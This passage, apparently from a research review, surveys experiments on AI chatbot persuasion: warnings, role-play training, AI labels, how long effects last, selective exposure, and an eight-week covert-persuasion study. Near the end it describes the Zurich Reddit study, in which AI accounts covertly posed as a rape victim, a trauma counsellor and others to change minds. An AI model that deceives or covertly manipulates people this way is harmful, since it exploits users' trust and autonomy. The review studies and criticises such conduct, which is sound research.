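Americans have argued about these issues for years, and most participants probably knew some arguments for their side. According to McGuire, people defending a truism need both a reason to resist and arguments to resist with. A warning gives them only the reason, so it may protect truisms less well.

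### Playing the part of a language model

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried a longer kind of training in *Train Yourself as an LLM*. Participants spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model that developers were training. They predicted the next word in a text, imitated example answers to questions, and chose between replies to earn a reward. They also saw how a model can learn stereotypes and produce emotional or personalized appeals. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI.

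Each of the 274 participants then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money from them for no particular cause, and one recommended hotels while favouring "featured" ones. The training lowered the odds of persuasion, with an odds ratio of 0.58 (interval 0.34 to 0.99). At this ratio, if half of the untrained people had been persuaded, about 37% of the trained people would have been.

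The interval only just excludes 1, which would mean no effect, and each combination of training and chatbot had about 46 people. Participants knew the money wasn't real and were told to act as if it were, but people may be freer with imaginary dollars or more willing to play along.

It is unclear why the training worked. It raised people's scores on a questionnaire about AI literacy, but those scores did not predict who resisted. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups. Perhaps the questionnaire did not measure what people had learned, or the examples of manipulation worked as a warning. Comparing the full training with a version without those examples would help separate these explanations.

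### Labels that say a machine wrote the message

Several proposed laws and the EU's AI Act rely on a simpler measure, labelling AI-generated content. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label.

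Support rose by 9.7 percentage points on average. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.1 points, interval −1.7 to 2.0), although nearly everyone who saw it believed it. Persuasion was 1.0 point lower with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could be due to chance. Older people may be an exception, because they reacted less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

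The researchers deliberately chose policies that few people have firm views on, such as importing medicines and paying student athletes. People who know little about a policy might be expected to rely heavily on the source, so the label had a good chance of affecting their views. But calling the model an expert may have offset any distrust of machines.

Other research on labels looks less consistent. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. In other research, people rated an AI source as less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. Much of the disagreement may arise because some studies ask people what they think of a message, while others measure whether it changes their views.

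Labelling a message as machine-written gives people no reason to think it is one-sided, and many people expect machines to be neutral. A warning alerts them that the machine may be trying to persuade them. This difference could explain why warnings worked and labels didn't, but the experiments also differed in models, topics and format. Researchers could test this explanation by randomly assigning people a label, a warning, both or neither before the same conversation.

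### Whether the defences also block good arguments

A defence that makes people ignore everything an AI tells them would block corrections as well as lies. A warning that works by lowering the weight people give to a message should likewise reduce accurate and inaccurate persuasion alike. If a person's existing view and a message each have a weight of 1, halving the message's effect means cutting its weight to a third, whether the message is true or false.

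Orchinik and Rand found that people's general trust in AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100 (interval −2.4 to 0.7), which is not a reliable drop. They take this as a sign that the warning was fairly well targeted. But people could keep trusting AI in general while discounting good arguments in the conversation they had been warned about. Orchinik and Rand did not test the warning on helpful persuasion, such as an AI correcting a conspiracy theory.

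The role-playing training seems to have blocked both kinds of persuasion. Fewer trained people gave to charity, and fewer gave money to the chatbot that solicited it for nothing. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible limitation. Among those who did pay, trained people gave the charity more on average than untrained people ($72 compared with $63) and gave the other chatbot less ($43 compared with $61). That pattern suggests some discernment, but it compares small groups of people who had already agreed to pay.

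Technique training has the best evidence that it doesn't reduce belief in true claims, because Guo and colleagues measured that belief directly and found no loss in people. However, teaching Gemini 2.5 Flash about persuasion strategies made it more doubtful of true claims, unless the researchers added a reminder that persuasion isn't proof of falsehood. Labels had so little effect on persuasion that they probably don't block good arguments or bad ones.

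Unlike a general warning, McGuire's original method doesn't affect how people judge most of what they hear, but it protects the chosen belief whether or not that belief is true. A student inoculated in 1961 to defend the belief that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray would have been better prepared to reject the evidence that later led doctors to stop recommending it.

### Attacking a truism with AI

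The experiments on warnings, training and labels don't test whether AI can persuade people to abandon a truism. They used political controversies, little-known policies, and requests for money or hotel bookings, none of which has near-unanimous support. The quiz experiments by Jones and colleagues come closer, since an AI often talked people out of correct answers they were very sure of. But the answer to a physics puzzle differs from a truism, because a person can work it out in private and has no reason to think that everyone agrees with it.

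A proper test would combine McGuire's design with a chatbot. Researchers would find beliefs that almost everyone rates near the top of the scale, and ask people whether they had ever heard an argument against them. They would then randomly assign people to a supportive defence, an inoculation, a general warning or no defence. A few days later, an AI would attack the belief using either the arguments refuted in the inoculation or any arguments at all, while a control group discussed a neutral topic.

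If McGuire's account applies to AI, belief in undefended truisms should drop the most, and inoculation should protect people much less when the AI can choose its own arguments. Practising against a chatbot that keeps raising new objections might work better, because people would learn to answer challenges they hadn't prepared for. Researchers would have to correct any false beliefs afterwards. In McGuire's experiment, refuting the arguments after the attack restored belief about as well as refuting them beforehand protected it.

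## Whether the change lasts and whether people listen outside experiments

Someone persuaded by a chatbot today may return to their old view by next year, and outside an experiment they might never have had the conversation. Both possibilities protect existing views, even among people who don't know the subject or haven't practised defending their position. Most experiments on AI persuasion aren't designed to detect either one.

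### What remains after five to ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the people who had discussed British policies with AI or human persuaders. About two-thirds of them, 2,782 people, rated the same policies again, typically ten months after the conversation. The table shows effects relative to a neutral conversation, in percentage points (pp).

| Persuader | Right after the conversation | Five to ten months later | 95% interval for the later effect |
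|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

At follow-up, AI kept about 14% of its effect and was still 1.5 percentage points more persuasive than the humans (interval 0.5 to 2.4). The humans' effect was no longer detectable, but given the interval, up to a quarter of it could have survived, so human persuasion doesn't necessarily fade faster. The researchers did not preregister the follow-up. People who had talked to AI were just as likely to return as people who had talked to humans, so dropout probably doesn't explain the difference between AI and human persuasion.

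The 2 points that remained are some evidence against a common objection to these experiments, that people only give the answers researchers seem to want. Someone who did that in January has less reason to give the same answer in September, when no chatbot has just argued with them.

The effect may fade quickly at first and then more slowly. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for cheaper college tuition. Support for this and similar policies rose by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and was still 0.21 points higher five weeks later. A three-minute video of a teacher had almost the same effect at both times.

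At that rate, the effect would halve about every six weeks, leaving 9% after five months and less than 1% after ten. Hackenburg and colleagues found 14%, although their interval goes as low as 3%. The two experiments used different models, countries and topics, so this is only a rough sign that part of the change can last after most of it has faded. Results differ for other subjects, with roughly a quarter to a third of the effect on American candidate preferences remaining after six weeks and belief in conspiracy theories staying lower for at least two months.

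### Why an attitude returns

The simplest explanation is that people forget. Suppose Priya rates a policy at 30 out of 100, with a weight of p = 4 in the updating formula. A chatbot makes a case for 80 with a weight of e = 1, so she moves to (120 + 80) / 5 = 40. If she later remembers only a fifth of the case, e falls to 0.2 and her rating falls back to about 32. People sometimes remember a conclusion after forgetting the reasons for it, which might be why some of the effect survives.

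Priya may also hear opposing arguments. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, a second AI's corrections more than reversed the first AI's effect. Opposing arguments on a current political issue are less thorough than those corrections, but they continue over time.

However, contrary messages that everybody hears don't do much to shrink a measured effect, because they move the control group too. Suppose Priya remembers everything, then reads an article that argues for 10 with e = 1. She drops from 40 to 35. Someone who started at 30 and never talked to the chatbot drops to 26, so the gap between them narrows only from 10 points to 9. If the article argues for 80 instead, Priya rises to 47 and the other person to 40, and the gap narrows to 7. An effect can therefore fade because other people catch up, without anyone going back to their old view.

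Friends are different because they react to the change. If Priya mentions at dinner that she now supports the policy, they may argue with her, and may do so at every dinner until she changes her mind back or stops mentioning it. This pressure should be strongest on beliefs tied to identity and weakest on obscure policies her friends have never thought about. It could also pull people back to a conspiracy theory if most of their friends believe it, even though the average believer in the experiments stayed less convinced.

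The follow-ups can't separate these explanations. Researchers could remind a random half of participants of the chatbot's arguments before asking for their views again. The reminder should restore much of the lost effect if people have mainly forgotten the arguments, but much less if friends have talked them out of their new views.

### Choosing not to listen

Selective exposure is the tendency to choose information that agrees with one's views over information that doesn't. William Hart, Dolores Albarracín and colleagues combined decades of experiments on it in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (2009). On average, people preferred information that agreed with them by about 0.36 standard deviations (SD). The preference was stronger when they held their view with conviction or connected it with their values, but weaker when they were confident in it. So people who are deeply committed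 to a view may be less likely to hear the case against it than people who are merely sure of it.

Chen and colleagues build on the political scientist John Zaller's point that people must receive a message before they can accept it. The average effect on a population is

share who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it

If a chatbot moves its listeners by 10 points but only 2% of people listen, average opinion moves by 0.2 points. Doubling the audience would move the average as much as doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness. The listeners are also likely to hold their views less firmly than other people, so the chatbot would probably move everyone else by less than 10 points.

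In earlier experiments by Chen and colleagues, AI was about as effective as real campaign advertisements, but models have since become more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that they outperformed the advertisements. Finding an audience is still difficult. Only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI, according to 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*.

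The 2025 paper estimated that AI would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting people to listen, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. But it described traditional methods as much easier to use on a large scale.

### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

People already use chatbots for other purposes, so slipping political arguments into ordinary conversations is one way around selective exposure. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this on 3,160 people over eight weeks. One randomly chosen group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation with an AI that openly tried to persuade them.

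Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no measure of support for the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The choice of topic can't explain this gap directly, because both AIs argued about the same policy, and the large effect of the open conversation shows that people's views on it weren't especially firm. But the topic did affect how often the covert chatbot had a chance to argue. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which the most common uses were practical guidance (28.8%), seeking information (24.4%) and writing (23.9%). Few people who want help with a recipe or a cover letter will bring up economic policy.

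Low exposure could explain the whole gap. If 9% of the covert group had received the equivalent of the open conversation and the rest had heard nothing, the average effect would have been 0.09 × 0.36, or about 0.03 SD. Many people hearing a sentence or two could also have produced the same average.

Somewhat shorter arguments probably don't explain why the covert chatbot lost nine-tenths of its effect. In *Just the facts*, an AI that kept its replies short wrote about half as many words and made about a third fewer claims than the standard version, yet reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as much. The covert chatbot must have presented far less argument than a normal conversation would, or presented it much less well.

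Some of the covert effect may have faded before the final survey. If arguments were spread evenly over the eight weeks and their effects halved every six weeks, about two-thirds of the total effect would have remained, so fading would explain only a small part of a tenfold difference.

Covertness could matter because it limits how much a chatbot can argue. A chatbot that has to hide its aim can't argue its case for ten minutes in reply to a question about mortgage rates. People might also respond differently when they know that an AI is trying to persuade them, but this explanation is less plausible because that knowledge should make open persuasion weaker, if anything. Telling people about the AI's aim made no detectable difference in *Just the facts*, and the warnings tested by Orchinik and Rand reduced persuasion.

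Dose therefore seems the most likely explanation, though the experiment wasn't designed to separate it from covertness. Researchers could test this by having a chatbot bring up the policy a set number of times, with arguments of a set length, and telling a random half of users what it was doing. If dose is what matters, users in both halves should change their minds more as the number of arguments rises.

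Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force users into an open argument. This reasoning is convincing for subjects people seldom raise with a chatbot, but less reassuring about health, money or relationships, which users bring up themselves.

### The case that real-world influence is small

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that persuasive AI has so far achieved very little outside experiments. Participants in experiments agree to listen, read long messages and trust the AI by default, which Tadepalli calls "easy-mode persuasion". Their willingness to take part may also mean they don't hold their views very firmly.

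The most direct evidence concerns text messages in the 2026 American midterm elections. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how campaigns loaded chatbots with approved material. These chatbots could hold thousands of conversations a day. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democratic candidate who used them, was "personally pretty against AI" but thought the chatbots would help voters feel heard.

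According to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters targeted, that means 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. Even if one in 20 of those long conversations changed a vote, the campaign would gain only about 9 to 17 votes.

The chatbots also record what voters care about, which campaigns can use in later messages, so persuasion may not be the main purpose of these texts. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) found that some people in the industry expected AI to transform campaigning, while others thought political texts were a limited and annoying tool that AI wouldn't improve.

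Tadepalli's evidence from the election results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and about 90% of the money came from Republicans. Effective persuasion should have produced a late swing to the Republicans, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. But an advertisement with AI-generated pictures has little in common with a conversation that answers a voter's objections. Polls can also be wrong for many other reasons, and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements.

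Foreign influence operations provide a third kind of evidence. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five of them, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation reaches real audiences. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The operations failed to get attention, so they don't show whether the posts would have persuaded anyone who read them.

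*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organization Forethought, reaches a similar conclusion. Linch's best guess is that AI's overall persuasive ability lies between that of the median person and that of the median professional, such as a salesperson or diplomat. Hackenburg and colleagues' AIs beat professional canvassers and champion debaters, but Linch's estimate also covers building relationships, capturing attention and shaping what whole groups talk about, which a short text chat with a stranger hardly tests. Linch also gives more weight to a general impression of AI's effects in the world than to the experiments, and is moderately uncertain about the estimate.

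### What this evidence could miss

Conversations with chatbots are private, so outsiders can't easily see whether a chatbot favours one side. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, points out that audits of political answers usually ignore what a chatbot remembers about its user. An audit that uses only fresh accounts could therefore miss a slant that appears only for certain people. To test the effect of memory, the researchers had 160 people in five states ask ChatGPT about the midterms from their own accounts, with its memory on and off.

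Users may not notice when a chatbot is advertising to them. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, argue that companies could easily use chatbots for covert advertising. Kalla's field experiment gives reason to doubt that hidden messages always work, but advertisers would have an advantage over the covert chatbot in that study. People often ask chatbots what to buy, so the subject would come up much more often.

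In *The AI's Poker Face*, spoken conversations with a chatbot shifted people's opinions compared with a control group, even when the researchers gave the model no side to argue.

Small effects can also matter when they reach many people. If a company made its chatbot argue covertly for a policy and 50 million people used the chatbot, an effect of 1 percentage point would add half a million supporters. No one could detect this in an election where the polls were off by four points. But it would require control over a popular chatbot, which a campaign or a troll farm doesn't have.

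A second reply to the sceptics is that people are using chatbots more. Chen and colleagues cited an estimate of 121 million daily users for the main chatbots in March 2025, and by May 2026 Tang and Shin put the number in the hundreds of millions. More conversations give AI more chances to influence people, and frequent ones could keep an effect from fading. If each conversation adds d points and a share r of the effect survives until the next, the total levels off at

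d / (1 − r)

If each conversation shifts someone's view by 2 points (d = 2) and the effect halves every six weeks, one conversation every four weeks would keep them about 5 points from their original view, and one a week would keep them about 18 points from it. These are upper estimates, because repeated arguments probably have diminishing returns.

There is little evidence about whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, studied 770 Italians who discussed climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation with an AI once a week for four weeks. People's conviction in their original position tended to stay much the same from week to week. But the study had no control group, and people first rated their conviction after the first conversation, so a lasting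 change from that conversation would have looked like stability. People who trusted AI more said the AI had changed their opinion more, though they may be poor judges of this.

The participants had also shown that they were unusually willing to listen. Of the 2,545 people the researchers initially invited, only 814 finished all four conversations.

The third reply is that selective exposure is weaker when people want advice. Hart and colleagues found that people can even prefer information that contradicts them if it helps them reach a goal. A committed partisan can ignore texts from the other party, but someone who is angry with their partner may ask a chatbot whether they are right to be angry. Only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages in the analysis cited by Zhao and colleagues concerned relationships or personal reflection, but ChatGPT has so many users that this is still many messages. In the experiment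 by Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks of sycophantic advice left people less satisfied with their social lives than neutral advice did.

Advice doesn't always change what people do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with 572 people, some of whom served as advisers. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won, after discussing the decision with ChatGPT, with one of the advisers or with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither the AI's nor the human advisers' advice changed how much they gave. When Hackenburg and colleagues instructed an AI to raise money for Save the Children, donations rose by 21 points. The two experiments involved different amounts and charities, but an adviser who is only helping someone decide may have much less effect than one arguing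 for a particular choice.

### An experiment on people who had asked for an argument

One experiment suggests that AI can change minds outside a paid study. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and publicly credit any reply that changes their view. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly had AI accounts join in. According to Linch, the accounts were more successful at changing minds than 98% of real users. OpenAI had earlier asked contractors to rate GPT-4o's arguments against ones from the same forum, and GPT-4o's reached only about the 78th percentile.

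The AI invented identities to make its case, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

The main objection to the experiment is about consent. People on the forum had agreed to hear opposing arguments from other people, but not to let researchers experiment on them or lie to them about sexual violence. The experiment could also harm people who never received the replies. Personal stories are useful on a forum like this only if readers can assume that most of them are true, and readers may come to doubt the accounts of abuse survivors.

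Linch calls the experiment unethical and unfair, but considers it more realistic because real manipulators won't ask for consent, so a study that does may underestimate them. But the lies also made the results less informative. A fake victim's story can persuade because it contains a good point, because readers feel sympathy, or because they think it would be cruel to disagree, and the 98th-percentile result doesn't show which. Researchers could get much of this realism by asking forum members to agree in advance that some replies over the next few months would come from AI, and by forbidding the AI to invent a life story.

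The comparison with other users was also unfair, because many people who comment on the forum write quick replies for fun, whereas an AI can write a long, careful one every time. Hackenburg and colleagues provide better evidence that AI outperforms skilled humans, because they randomly assigned people to persuaders who had prepared and could win prizes.

The audience limits what the experiment can show about firm commitments. The forum's rules require people to be open to changing their view, so everyone who posts has already agreed to listen. Crediting a stranger with a good argument is also normal there and has no social consequences, while admitting the same thing to one's family or party might have some. The sample also excluded people who would never invite strangers to argue about their religion or marriage.
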